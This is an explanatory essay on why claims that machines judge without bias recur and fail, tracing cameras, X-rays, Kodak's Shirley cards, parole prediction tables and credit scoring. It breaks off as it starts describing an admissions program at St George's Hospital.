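# Claims that machines judge without bias: why they recur and how they fail

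## What does it mean to say that a machine judges without bias?

People have long hoped that a machine could see, measure or decide without the prejudices of the person who would otherwise do the job. Scientists, officials and companies have claimed this for cameras, self-recording laboratory instruments, statistical scores and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Image of Objectivity*, the historians of science Daston and Galison (1992) quote the French physiologist E. J. Marey, who in the 1870s called devices that traced the pulse and the breath as curves on paper "patient and exact observers" whose records had an "unimpeachable fidelity". The Bennett School (2020), a public policy institute at the University of Cambridge, reported a similar defence of software that helps decide who gets a job, a mortgage or bail. Organisations argued that the software cost less, was more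 consistent and made the process "neutral". Both claims rest on the argument that a machine's result deserves trust because the machine, unlike a person, is neither tired nor partial.

The argument depends on the word "unbiased", which can mean at least four things. A process may be hands-off, meaning that nobody intervenes in individual cases, so no clerk can favor a friend. It may be consistent, giving similar outputs for similar inputs. Its errors may fall equally on different groups of people. Or it may be value-free, with no choice built into it about what matters and who should bear the harm from a mistake.

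Consistency is appealing because people are so bad at it. In 2007, Stanford researchers analysing asylum decisions in the United States found one judge who approved 5% of claims and another who approved 88%. CCCB Lab, the online magazine of a cultural centre in Barcelona, uses the case to distinguish bias from noise, which is variation among decisions that ought to agree. Unless the two judges heard very different kinds of claim, an applicant's fate depended heavily on which judge they happened to get. A computer that applied one rule to every file would remove that element of chance, but the rule might still be a bad one.

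### A lending rule with clean hands

Suppose a bank writes a program that refuses a loan to everyone from one postcode and grants one to everyone else. No employee touches an individual file, and any two applicants from the same postcode get the same answer. The program is hands-off and consistent. (Two neighbours on either side of the boundary, with equal wages and equal debts, get different answers. But the postcode is the program's only input, and it was the bank that settled which inputs count.)

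Now put people in the town. There are 1,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. In the refused postcode live 400 of group A and 100 of group B, and 90% of applicants everywhere would repay. Of the 450 people in group A who would repay, the program turns away 360, or 80%. Of the 450 in group B it turns away 90, or 20%. These percentages are false positive rates: the share of people without the predicted outcome, here default, whom an instrument wrongly flags. The rate is four times as high for group A, although the program holds no record of anybody's group. Had equal numbers of each group lived in the postcode, the two rates would match, and the code would be the same to the last character. (Equal false positive rates are only one way to measure equal error, and the measures can conflict.)

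The program is not value-free either. Somebody at the bank decided that an address is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan, and that avoiding 50 people who would not repay justifies turning away 450 who would.

Other procedures also have some of these properties without the rest. A lottery for loans is hands-off and, on average, spreads its errors evenly, but it gives identical applicants different answers. A loan officer who follows a written checklist can be perfectly consistent while handling every case in person.

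Stinson (2022), in the philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes a case similar to the postcode rule. In 2020, Toronto school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet waited longest. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Using American census data for 2000, Stinson calculated that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. The same ordering does no harm at a conference registration desk, where everyone gets a badge in the end. So it makes little sense to ask whether alphabetical order is biased without knowing what is being allocated, and to whom.

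Accuracy is separate from all four. In the town above, the postcode program is correct for 500 of 1,000 applicants, no better than a coin toss. If nine in ten applicants from the refused postcode would default, and one in ten from elsewhere, the program would be correct 90% of the time. It would still turn away 31% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 3% of those in group B. An accurate program can therefore spread its mistakes very unevenly, while a lottery gives every applicant the same chance but predicts poorly. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) summarises a related distinction by the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which objectivity can lie in people's interaction with the world, in an individual's thinking, or in how a group reaches agreement. Accuracy falls under the first of these and freedom from prejudice under the second.

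### Three ideals of a faithful record

Scientists have at times deliberately given up accuracy to avoid influencing the result. Daston and Galison found evidence of this in scientific atlases, the books of reference pictures from which anatomists, botanists and astronomers learn what to look for. They traced three ideals through these atlases, first in their 1992 article and later in *Objectivity* (2007).

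Atlas makers of the eighteenth century pursued truth to nature. They wanted to show the general form rather than the peculiarities of a single specimen, so the naturalist selected, corrected and told the artist what to draw. Snowflakes, for example, were drawn as symmetrical (review of the book in American Scientist, 2008). Atlas makers were open about using their judgement and thought it gave an atlas its worth.

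In the middle of the nineteenth century, a rival ideal called mechanical objectivity took hold. It meant recording or deciding by a fixed procedure, so that no person's will or interpretation intervened. Snowflakes look lopsided in photographs, and this now counted in the picture's favour. In 1882 a Georgia court praised a photograph as the testimony of an impartial witness, the sun. Tracings and pressure gauges with a moving stylus also served the ideal, but not all photography did. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, blended photographic portraits into composite "types", which was closer to the older aim.

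Avoiding intervention could make images less accurate. Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of diseased tissue in 1927, granted that drawings had many virtues but held that photographs were far superior as proof. He corrected nothing except dust and cracks, and he left the torn fringes of his samples in the prints to show this. "Accuracy had to be sacrificed on the altar of objectivity," Daston and Galison write. His effort to avoid intervention still involved a good deal of it, because he kept the photographers and engravers under continuous control and gave them detailed instructions.

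Students cannot learn which variations are normal from unretouched specimens alone. Twentieth-century scientists responded with the ideal of trained judgement, which holds that a record needs an experienced reader to interpret it. The preface to a 1941 atlas of electroencephalograms, which are tracings of the brain's electrical activity, promised to train the reader to diagnose "from subjective criteria". It described measurements as useful but a "seeing eye" as the most valuable instrument a specialist could have. The older ideal has lasted better outside the laboratory. People still tend to call objective whatever "speaks for itself", as The MIT Press Reader's *The Myth of Objective Data* observes, long after scientists dropped the idea that machines show things as they are.

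Daston and Galison conclude from this history that objectivity relates to subjectivity "as wax to seal". Each form of objectivity is shaped by the particular kind of subjectivity it is meant to keep out, and none keeps out everything personal. Mechanical objectivity was meant to exclude scientists' pet theories and sense of beauty, but it did not govern which organ they chose to photograph, or why. The four meanings of "unbiased" can be read the same way. Hands-off processes keep out meddling, and consistent ones keep out caprice. Equal error rates guard against burdening one group more than another, and a value-free design would exclude the designer's interests. A person who calls a machine unbiased usually has one of these dangers in mind, while a listener may be worried about another.

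The sociologist Angèle Christin applies the three ideals to software in *From daguerreotypes to algorithms* (2016). Christin compares what people claim for the objectivity of machines with what they claim for that of human experts, and argues that the ideals help explain current disputes about algorithms and accountability in expert fields. The ideals fit these disputes well. A vendor who offers courts a risk score because judges are erratic is appealing to mechanical objectivity, while a judge who wants the score as one consideration among several is appealing to trained judgement. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, quoted in The Hedgehog Review (2014), makes a similar contrast between an editor's authority, which rests on the choices of trained experts, and an algorithm's, which rests on "the proceduralized choices of a machine". Gillespie adds that human operators design the machine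 to automate some stand-in for human judgement, which makes it hard to treat the two as opposites.

### Models, labels and thresholds

People use the word "algorithm" in different senses, and much of the disagreement over biased algorithms comes from this. Stinson notes that some people mean bare mathematics, which nobody could sensibly accuse of prejudice, while others mean a whole system at work in a police force or a personnel department, which obviously can discriminate. Stinson settles on a middle sense common in computer science, a set of well-defined rules for a specific task.

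The postcode program is an algorithm that somebody wrote by hand. Most current systems instead contain a trained model, whose rules nobody wrote line by line. In an example from Excavating AI, a developer building a model to tell apples from oranges collects thousands of pictures and attaches the right word to each. The software analyses the pictures statistically and adjusts itself until it can supply the word for a new one. The attached word is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. A lender's labels might be "repaid" or "defaulted", taken from old files that can cover only people the bank lent to. Where the label is an earlier human decision, such as whom a firm hired, the model learns to repeat that decision and can inherit the bias of whoever made it, as Data & Society's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) warns.

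Such a model usually produces a number, like a 17% chance of default. Somebody has to choose the threshold at which that number becomes a decision, and where it should be set depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a different sort of trained model. It has learned from very large amounts of text and answers requests in words. When asked which of two essays is better, it writes a verdict, often with reasons, and there may be no score or cut-off that an outsider could inspect.

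### Can an algorithm be neutral?

Freedom from built-in values is the hardest of the four meanings to test and the one technology companies most like to claim. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way". In *Algorithmic neutrality*, the philosopher Phillips-Brown (2023) asks what such neutrality could mean and whether it is possible.

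The definition of a neutral system starts from the system's aim, meaning what makes it the kind of thing it is. A photocopier's aim is to copy. Many photocopiers will not copy banknotes, and to that extent they are not neutral, because a concern for sound money affects what they copy. Phillips-Brown calls such a concern an external value because it lies outside the system's aim. A system is neutral if no external value shapes its output. A search engine's aim is relevance. When the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over competitors, the charge was that the company's financial interest had displaced relevance.

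Phillips-Brown argues that search engines cannot be neutral even when their owners behave well, because relevance has several dimensions. For example, two pages might answer the query "hurricane". One is long and explains how hurricanes form, but spends time on an obscure storm and on forest fires. The other is short and covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The long page is more informative, while the short one covers a better-known storm and a disaster more like a hurricane. There is no correct way to weigh these merits against each other, so neither page is more relevant overall, nor are they equally relevant. The search engine must still put one above the other, so something other than relevance has to settle the order.

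The searcher's purpose sometimes fixes the weights, Phillips-Brown concedes, but a curious child who types "hurricanes" has no purpose definite enough to do so. Choosing at random doesn't settle the matter either, because someone must first decide what to randomize. Suppose a newspaper can interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from the six names, the chance that a Democrat gets the interview is one in three. If it draws the party first, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has one chance in four and each Republican one in eight.

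The argument rests on the widely held premise that some things are truly incomparable, which some philosophers reject. Also, even if relevance does not settle how to rank pages, it does not follow that values do. An engineer may keep the weights that came with the software without making any value judgement. The lottery example partly answers this objection, since even a default kept without thought favours some pages over others, and somebody could have changed it.

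The same difficulty arises outside search. A child-welfare system that sorts children into low, medium and high risk needs a threshold, and the term "high risk" doesn't determine whether it should be 10%, 21% or 50%. A score that combines a defendant's chance of committing a new crime with their chance of missing a court date requires a decision about how much weight to give each.

Even if every system relies on some outside values, some systems can be more biased than others, and complaints about them can be worthwhile. Phillips-Brown separates external values that supplement an aim, by breaking ties the aim leaves open, from values that override it, by putting a worse result above a better one. Supplementing is unavoidable, though people can still object to the particular values used. Overriding is avoidable but sometimes right. For example, a search engine should override relevance to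 withhold child abuse images. Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself, and is therefore a poor defence against a charge of unfairness.

A company can fall back on a narrower claim, for example that no political values entered the ranking. That can be true, but if the engineers give heavy weight to how well known a subject is, a small party will rank lower even though nobody meant to harm it. The party will have grounds to complain, because another weighting would have produced equally relevant results.

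The bank may have adopted its postcode rule because it wrongly thought postcodes were an easy way to predict who would repay, or because a manager wanted to keep certain people out and put that ahead of lending to those who would repay. A refused applicant would get the same letter in either case. The choice to use postcodes is a hidden judgement, a human decision that shapes a machine's output but cannot be seen in it.

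## Did photography take the observer out of the picture?

A photograph seems to leave less room for hidden judgement than a bank's lending rule, because light makes the picture and no one decides where each mark goes. Early admirers wrote as if nobody made photographs. William Henry Fox Talbot, one of the inventors of photography, believed his house was the first building known "to have drawn its own picture". The critic Elizabeth Eastlake wrote in 1857 that photography's business was to give the impartial evidence of facts that "only an unreasoning machine can give". *Ocular Proof* (Carter, 2010), a history of photographs as legal evidence, collects many such statements.

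Marey, the physiologist who praised the fidelity of self-recording instruments, predicted in 1878 that graphical expression would soon replace every other kind wherever scientists had a movement or a change to record. He thought ordinary language was a clumsy tool for exact measures, whereas traced curves and high-speed photographs were in the "language of the phenomena themselves". Daston and Galison point out that scientists of the time valued the machine partly because it had no theories and could not judge, so it could not bend the facts to suit a theory.

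The Georgia Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a murder case in 1882. A jury had convicted a man named Franklin after seeing a photograph of the victim's cut throat. The victim had been buried, so witnesses would otherwise have had to describe the wound from memory. Franklin objected to the photograph, but Chief Justice Jackson upheld its use in *Franklin v. State* because the court could not "conceive of a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun". Jackson thought the photograph would be more accurate than anyone's memory, which is plausible for details such as the length of a cut. But somebody had chosen the angle, the distance and the light, and a lawyer can't cross-examine a photograph about those choices.

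### Galton's composite criminals

Francis Galton wanted to use the camera to show the typical face of a group. Artists could try to draw one, but he complained that striking individual cases biased even the best of them, and that no two agreed. In 1878 he offered composite photographs instead. He wrote that their merit was "mechanical precision" and that they were subject to no errors except those found in all photographs.

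To make a composite, Galton exposed one photographic plate to a series of portraits. If ten portraits are exposed equally, a scar on one face affects only a tenth of the exposure at that spot and almost vanishes. Features that all ten share, such as eyes and a mouth in roughly the same place, build up into a clear image. Daston and Galison note that for family portraits, the exposure given to each person could instead depend on how closely they were related. Someone had to decide how much a cousin should count, and the finished print would not show that decision.

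Galton's first subjects were men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery. He started with them because he already had a large collection of prisoners' photographs from Sir Edmund Du Cane, the Director-General of Prisons, and because the photographs showed the men at about the same size and in much the same pose. Police and courts had already decided whose faces could be in the collection, and Galton had grouped violent offenders together expecting to find criminal types.

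The composites were much better looking than the men in them. Galton reported that the men's "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared and a common humanity had prevailed. He concluded that the pictures represented "not the criminal, but the man who is liable to fall into crime", though one could instead conclude that violent criminals have no characteristic face.

Galton's own explanation of the composite's good looks undermines his claim that it showed a face liable to crime. He wrote that all composites are handsomer than their components because averaging removes the irregularities that blemish each face. A composite of clergymen would improve in the same way. To identify a face liable to crime, he needed to compare the prisoners' composite with one of similar men who had never been convicted, and to show a difference. He presented another set of pictures alongside the criminals',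 but only to show how easily almost any two faces combine. He also remarked that faces resemble one another far more than people notice. The composite showed an average of some prisoners' features, and the liability to crime was Galton's own inference, which researchers attempted again with a computer in 2016.

Galton was partly right. Two operators using the same portraits and exposure times would get nearly the same composite, while two artists drawing from those portraits would not get the same face. He had made the blending consistent, but he still chose the faces and decided what the result meant.

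### Reading an X-ray plate

Nobody could judge an X-ray against an artist's drawing from life, because no artist could see a living bone. Rudolf Grashey's X-ray atlas of normal anatomy was one of the standard German atlases and went through six printings between 1905 and 1939. He retouched the images as little as possible, and when an uneven emulsion forced him to add a few outlines by hand, he told the reader. He also warned that an untouched plate could be misleading.

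An X-ray image is a shadow, and its size and shape depend on where the tube stands. If the tube is 100 centimetres from the plate and a bone is 10 centimetres in front of the plate, the shadow will be about 11% larger than the bone. If the tube is moved to 60 centimetres, the shadow will be 20% larger than the bone, though the patient has not moved. Grashey warned that shifting the tube or turning the limb could also make some contours disappear and others appear.

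Knowing anatomy was not enough to correct for this. An X-ray plate misses some parts of the body and includes traces that match nothing an anatomist could find by dissection. Flattening the body into two dimensions also distorts it. The remedy was to X-ray a skeleton with metal tags on its parts, so that readers could learn where each part would appear in the picture.

The hardest problem was that healthy people differ. An X-ray plate may accurately show an unusually shaped bone without showing whether the shape is a sign of disease. Grashey collected striking but harmless variations and published them as "wanted posters", as he called them, so that doctors would not mistake them for disease. Daston and Galison read this as a transfer of responsibility from the atlas maker to the reader. Earlier atlas makers had decided what was typical and drawn it, whereas Grashey printed many individual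 cases and left readers to develop the judgement themselves, in keeping with the ideal of trained judgement.

Surgeons in the United States worried about untrained people reading X-rays. Patients were beginning to bring X-rays to court in malpractice suits, and one doctor warned that an operator could exaggerate a deformity "either by wilfulness or negligence". Another wanted witnesses to swear to the exact placement of the patient and instruments. The American Surgical Association unanimously advised its members to learn to read the plates. Surgeons had an obvious interest in casting doubt on evidence against them, but Grashey, who was promoting the technique, described the same distortions.

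Courts admitted X-ray pictures even when specialists disagreed about them. *Photographs as Evidence* (Kenner, 1905) describes an Illinois case in which a passenger said that a collision between electric cars had displaced his heart. The expert who made his X-ray picture swore that it was accurate, but an expert for the railway testified that it had not been properly taken and was of little or no value. The state's Supreme Court held that this criticism was no reason to exclude the picture, and Kenner gives the general rule that the jury decides how much weight to give it. Jurors who could not read an X-ray plate therefore had to decide which expert to believe.

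### The witness behind the photograph

William Mumler, a photographer in Boston and then New York, sold portraits in which a faint figure, supposedly a dead relative or friend, appeared beside the sitter. In Boston, a former client recognised one of these figures as his wife, who was still alive, according to National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'*. In 1869, an investigator who had posed as a customer brought Mumler before a New York court on a charge of fraud.

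According to the American Museum of Photography's *William Mumler*, the preliminary hearing lasted seven days. Several photographers explained how darkroom tricks could produce the same effect, and a former judge who was a spiritualist spoke for Mumler. The prosecution also had a portrait by the photographer Abraham Bogardus that showed the showman P. T. Barnum with the ghost of Abraham Lincoln hovering over him. Rorotoko (2009), a site where scholars discuss their books, describes it as an exhibit meant to show that mechanical means were enough to make such a picture. The judge found Mumler's pictures suspicious but let him go free, ruling that the prosecution had not proved its case. Connecticut College explains that this was largely because the prosecution could not establish which trick Mumler had used.

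Sceptics suspected double exposure, a technique close to the one Galton later used openly. If they were right, the camera had worked properly and recorded two people on one plate. The deception was in telling a grieving customer that the two had been in the room together, and the print alone couldn't show whether they had.

Lawyers disagreed about how to treat photographs as evidence. In a Massachusetts dispute over a will in the 1860s, one side called photographs of the disputed handwriting "hearsay of the sun". Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as true, and courts generally exclude it because the other side can't question whoever made it. An 1869 article in *The American Law Register* replied that a photograph repeats what the apparatus recorded "syllable for syllable". By then some judges knew enough about cameras to be wary. In 1871 a New York judge held that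 a court relying on a photograph would have to ask about the lens, the angle, the focus, the sensitivity of the plate and the photographer's skill.

The courts eventually compromised. Carter reports the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin's argument that judges made photographs manageable by comparing them to maps and diagrams, which courts already accepted. A witness would say what they had seen, and the photograph would illustrate their testimony. This was the standard in the United States by the 1880s, and British courts followed in the mid-1890s. John Wigmore, whose treatise on evidence became a standard authority, wrote that a picture was either "somebody's testimony" or nothing.

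This answered the hearsay objection, since the lawyers now had a person to question. But that person might know little about the picture. Mnookin's *Photographic Evidence* explains that the witness can be anyone familiar with what the photograph shows and need not be the photographer. A neighbour can truthfully swear that a picture shows the right street corner without knowing that the lens makes the oncoming traffic look further away than it was.

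Legal doctrine treated photographs as illustrations, but *The Similitude of the Wound* (Siegel, 2011) finds that in practice they often served as independent proof. *Gaining/Losing Perspective on the Law, or Keeping Visual Evidence in Perspective* (Buccafusco, 2004) describes an example from Mnookin's research. The state's leading witness to a killing had helped a photographer stage the scene as the witness described it, although at least two other eyewitnesses remembered it differently. In law, the photograph was worth no more than the witness's word, but a critic at the time thought it would fix the witness's version in the jurors' memory and might well win the verdict.

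Carter cites a 1997 experiment by Kevin Douglas and colleagues that gives some support to this concern. Mock jurors who saw gruesome photographs of a murder were more likely to convict than those who did not. The reason may have been horror rather than excessive faith in the camera, so the experiment does not show that jurors mistake illustrations for proof.

### Kodak's Shirley cards

Wigmore's rule relies on a witness being able to notice when a picture is wrong. With colour film, manufacturers made some of the choices that affect a picture's accuracy in the factory, years before anyone took the picture. Until 1954 Kodak included processing in the price of its film. The US government then made the company separate the two, and independent laboratories needed printing machines small enough to use. Kodak designed one and sent customers a negative along with a finished print of the same picture,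 a portrait of a studio model named Shirley Page. A technician printed the negative, compared the result with Kodak's print and adjusted the machine until they matched. Ray DeMoulin, who ran the division responsible, calls this "almost a foolproof operation" in NPR's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014).

Other models replaced Page over the years, but technicians called every card a Shirley. The early models were all white, and the cards often bore the word "normal". Lorna Roth, a communication scholar at Concordia University in Montreal, reconstructed the cards' history from interviews with people in the industry. Her essay *A Matter of Skin* (Revista ZUM, 2016) dates the first card to the 1940s, somewhat earlier than DeMoulin does.

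Roth became interested in 1995, when the owner of a Kodak printing machine complained that dark skin came out muddy or ashen whatever settings he tried. The Shirley card was therefore only part of the problem. Kodak had designed the film's emulsion, the light-sensitive coating, to favour lighter skin, which reflects more light. Film can also hold detail only within a limited range of brightness. If a photographer exposes a class portrait for the pale children, the dark faces lose their features. A longer exposure brings them back but washes out the pale ones. Because laboratories matched their machines to the Shirley card, they all printed pale faces correctly but could all make the same errors with dark ones.

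In the 1950s, parents in Rochester, New York, where Kodak had its headquarters, complained about school graduation pictures in which black children had no visible features. Individual portraits looked better because the photographer could compensate for each child. Kodak's staff discussed the complaints, but executives told Roth that the company changed the film in the 1960s and 1970s because of two groups of business customers. Chocolate advertisers could not distinguish dark from milk chocolate in their pictures, and furniture makers could not tell one wood from another.

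Some people inside the company also pushed for change. Jim Lyon, who joined Kodak in the 1970s, told NPR that he began using many black models in tests to make a film that reproduced everyone's skin properly. In the early 1980s Kodak introduced a film intended for weddings, where white gowns and black suits appear side by side. The company said a later consumer film could "photograph the details of a dark horse in low light", which Roth suspects was a coded reference to dark skin. In 1996 and 1997 Kodak produced cards with black, white and Asian women, all of them rather pale. Laboratories were slow to adopt them, probably because they were used to the old card.

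Kodak's engineers first told Roth that only scientific reasoning had shaped the film. Dark skin does reflect less light, and any film with a narrow range will have trouble capturing light and dark skin in the same picture. Priceonomics quotes Roth's answer that chemists could have made emulsions more sensitive to yellow, brown and reddish skin from the start, had they recognised the need. The later films partly support her, because they show that Kodak could widen the range once important customers asked, but they don't show that its chemists could have done so in the 1940s. Roth thinks the designers had little awareness of race in their work, and she does not accuse them of malice. She notes that most people who bought cameras in the 1950s were white.

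### What photographs could still prove

Photographs could still be good evidence. In *Luco v. United States* (1859), the first American precedent for their use, the Supreme Court compared photographs of seals and signatures and concluded that a land grant was forged. Justice Grier wrote that the judges fully agreed on this from evidence set before their eyes. Carter adds that the court could not have reached this decision from verbal testimony alone. Photographs could also be used to correct witnesses. In a Massachusetts larceny trial that Kenner describes, defence witnesses swore that the accused had stopped wearing side whiskers before a certain date, but the prosecution produced a photograph taken after that date in which he had whiskers. In a New York criminal case, the defence used an X-ray to argue that the object in the back of a victim's head was a whole bullet, not a fragment as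 the prosecution claimed.

These photographs were useful because each answered a narrow question and people could check the rest. Somebody had to establish when the man with the whiskers sat for his portrait, and a doctor had to explain the X-ray. The pictures were hands-off in that light and chemistry formed the image without anyone drawing it, although people arranged everything before and after. They were also fairly consistent, since the same scene, film and settings gave much the same result. But somebody always decided what to show and which details mattered, and colour film reproduced some skin tones less accurately than others. This inaccuracy didn't matter for proving that a man had whiskers, where it was enough that nobody had drawn them on, but a parent looking at a class photograph also needed the film to work equally well for every child.

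## Did statistical scores take opinion out of decisions about people?

A parole board has to predict how a prisoner will behave after release. *History, Race, and Prediction* (Gross, 2008) reports that early American boards relied mainly on a brief interview with each prisoner, and other interests easily influenced their decisions. In Alabama in 1940, nearly twice as many black prisoners as white ones won parole, because white employers who wanted farm hands and domestic servants wrote to the board asking for them. In Illinois, officials sold parole for cash and political favours. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) describes how this came out in 1926, after escaping prisoners killed a deputy warden and police found letters about the scheme in his office.

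The governor appointed a commission of independent experts. One of them, the sociologist Ernest Burgess of the University of Chicago, proposed an actuarial score, a number computed by a fixed rule from a person's recorded traits to predict their conduct. Recht (2025) writes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Burgess thought a score could be less political, fairer and more accurate than the board's existing practice.

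### Burgess's parole table

For his 1928 report, Burgess took the files of 1,000 men paroled from each of three Illinois institutions and sorted them on 21 factors, such as type of offence, criminal record and nationality. He then compared each category's rate of parole violation with the institution's average. At Joliet prison, the average was 28.4%. The rate was 12.2% for men with a record of regular work, 24.3% for irregular work, 30.3% for casual work and 44.4% for men who had never worked. A man got one point for each factor on which his category violated parole less often than the institution's average, so the highest possible score was 21.

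The point totals did well at separating the Joliet men who violated parole from those who didn't. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the original table, in which one of the 68 men with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Recht describes these men as committing new crimes, but the table also counts minor violations, which made up three of the 19 and more than half of the violations in the group with ten points.

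Opinion could enter when a clerk scored a prisoner's file. Suppose a prisoner at Joliet has nine points from the other 20 factors, and the clerk has only his work history left to score, which is a string of short jobs. If the clerk writes "irregular work", the prisoner gets a tenth point and joins a group in which 34.1% violated parole, but if the clerk writes "casual work", he stays in the nine-point group, in which 43.9% did. That choice of word changes his expected chance of failure by almost ten percentage points, and nobody could tell this from the percentage the parole board receives.

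Some categories left the clerk even more room for judgment. One factor was the prisoner's "social type", with choices that included hobo, ne'er-do-well, gangster, drunkard and farm boy, and a man could easily fit more than one. When a researcher in Minnesota sorted 198 parolees into a similar list of types twice, he put only half of them in the same type both times. That was still far better than chance, and clearer definitions later helped. In an Illinois sample of men paroled from 1940 to 1944, a second classification agreed with the first 83% of the time, and social type was among the most useful predictors. None of the men classed as "erring citizens" violated parole, compared with 48% of those classed as drug addicts. The clerk's opinion evidently helped to predict violations, so using social type kept opinion in the score.

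The scores also included race. Burgess included nationality, and Stevenson and Cox report that his private notes for the neighbourhood factor listed "negro neighborhoods" as a category. Burgess's former research assistant, Clark Tibbitts, published a similar table in 1931 for youths paroled from the Illinois reformatory at Pontiac. It gave "white marks" for favourable facts and "black marks" for unfavourable ones. Being black counted as unfavourable, as did coming from or returning to a "Negro" community, so the table could penalise a youth several times for much the same thing. Ferris Laune, the first actuary in the Illinois prisons, treated stupidity as a warning sign but proposed measuring it against the average intelligence of a prisoner's race.

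Stevenson and Cox trace these categories to eugenic criminology, which attributed most crime to people with inborn defects. Their evidence about Burgess is partly indirect. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, but most of his research was about cities and social conditions. They don't think the origins of risk scores settle whether courts should use them now.

Illinois began using the tables in 1933. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, told prison officials that in almost every case the statistics "justify common sense observations", such as that married men did better than single men. He also warned against using a score "too mechanically". If a prisoner belonged to a group in which 30% violated parole, the board still had to decide whether he was likely to be among them. The board also drew on a psychiatrist's report and a hearing with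 the prisoner, and gave some weight to public feeling.

Some psychologists thought the board could learn nothing about an individual from a group's rate. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of doing so, since he is certain either to reoffend or to go straight. Recht contrasts this with the epidemiologist Bradford Hill's reply to similar criticism in medicine, which was that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience with past patients would be useless too. Hill's reply is a good defence of learning from groups, but it leaves open which group to use. The invented prisoner with ten points belongs both to a group with a violation rate of 34.1% and to the group of men with irregular work, whose rate was 24.3%.

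The tables aged badly. A table based on federal prisoners released in 1933 and 1934 gave erratic results for prisoners released in the following six months. In Illinois, violation rates fell so far that a table issued in 1938 overestimated the risk for men paroled in 1939 and 1940. Schuessler describes it as having "memory but not foresight". Across 22 published tables, using the scores instead of making the same prediction for everyone reduced errors by an average of only 16%. (How such scores compare with the judgement of experts is a separate question.)

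Burgess had interpreted the falling failure rates more favorably. At one institution, failures were 40% below what the table predicted, and 18.8% below after he adjusted for the parole board's having chosen better risks. He gave some of the credit to parole officers, who received the scores and were supposed to prevent the predicted failures. If the scores helped them do so, the table would look less accurate because fewer of the failures it predicted would occur.

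### Credit scores

Lenders in the 1950s also had to predict conduct. A loan officer typically interviewed an applicant, checked references and judged the applicant's character, a method that became known as judgmental lending. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded Fair Isaac, a company that later sold lenders scorecards to use instead.

A scorecard gives points for the answers on an application form, but unlike Burgess's table, it gives more points to stronger predictors. Suppose 60% of past customers who repaid owned their homes, compared with 30% of those who defaulted. Owning a home then doubles the odds that an applicant will repay. Renting, true of 40% of repayers and 70% of defaulters, cuts the odds to 57% of what they were. In a common design, the points are the logarithms of these ratios, so adding points has the same effect as multiplying odds. The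 designer has to correct for answers that overlap, such as owning a home and having lived there for a long time. The lender then chooses a threshold for granting loans.

Lending based on loan officers' judgment had a poor record. Many lenders discounted a wife's earnings because they assumed she would have children and stop work. Congress outlawed credit discrimination by sex and marital status in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, and in 1976 it added race, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds. The Federal Reserve's rules under the Act gave special status to any credit scoring system that was "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, a lender had to base its system on a comparison of recent creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods and keep checking that it still worked. The rules classed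 every other method as judgmental.

The distinction mattered most for age. A statistically sound system could award points for age, as long as age did not count against people of 62 or over. A lender who relied on judgment could consider age only where it bore on something else relevant to repayment, such as how soon the applicant's income would fall at retirement. No lender could use race or sex under either method. A lender with a statistically sound system could also still face a complaint that an apparently neutral question on the form harmed one group more than another.

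In 1982 the marketing scholar Noel Capon objected that scorecard designers would accept any trait that predicted repayment, without asking why it did. A postcode could earn an applicant points on that basis. Fair Isaac essentially answered that lenders should judge a trait by whether it predicts repayment, because loan officers' explanations were often just prejudices.

In 2003 Congress asked the Federal Reserve to study how credit scoring affected different groups. Credit files do not record race, so the Federal Reserve matched about 300,000 anonymous files with Social Security records that did. Its 2007 *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* found that, on a scale that ranked everyone from 0 to 100, the average score was about 54 for non-Hispanic white people, 38 for Hispanic people and 26 for black people.

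A gap like this could arise if something in the credit files acts as a proxy for race, predicting default only because it indicates a person's probable race. To test this, the Federal Reserve's researchers built a scoring model and then rebuilt it using only white borrowers, so that it could not learn to use anything as a proxy for race. The two models gave people similar scores. The report concluded that the credit characteristics were not proxies for race, ethnicity or sex, although a few were limited proxies for age. Those few also predicted default in their own right, so removing them would have made the scores less accurate.

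This is strong evidence against one kind of bias, but it relies on a narrow definition of a proxy. If low wages or a lack of savings cause late payments, those late payments will predict default among both white and black borrowers. They will pass the test even if past discrimination is why one group has less saved. The score can therefore treat people with the same credit history alike and still pass on the effects of whatever made one group's histories worse.

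The Federal Reserve also checked whether the same score meant the same risk for everyone. Black borrowers had payment problems somewhat more often than their scores predicted, so the scores did not exaggerate their recorded risk. Recent immigrants did better than their scores predicted. Their short credit histories made them look like young people, who tend to be worse risks, and the Federal Reserve suggested that records of rent payments or of credit in their home countries might help. It judged that scoring had probably widened access to credit and left less room for loan officers' prejudice, but it had little direct evidence from before scoring was introduced.

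### The program at St George's

A lender can at least check a scorecard against repayments, but a computer program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London was designed to predict the opinions of the school's own selectors. The selectors read the written applications and rejected about three-quarters of the candidates without an interview. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, a vice-dean who took part in the selection, studied how his colleagues chose and wrote the program to reproduce their decisions. He hoped to save work and remove inconsistencies between assessors.

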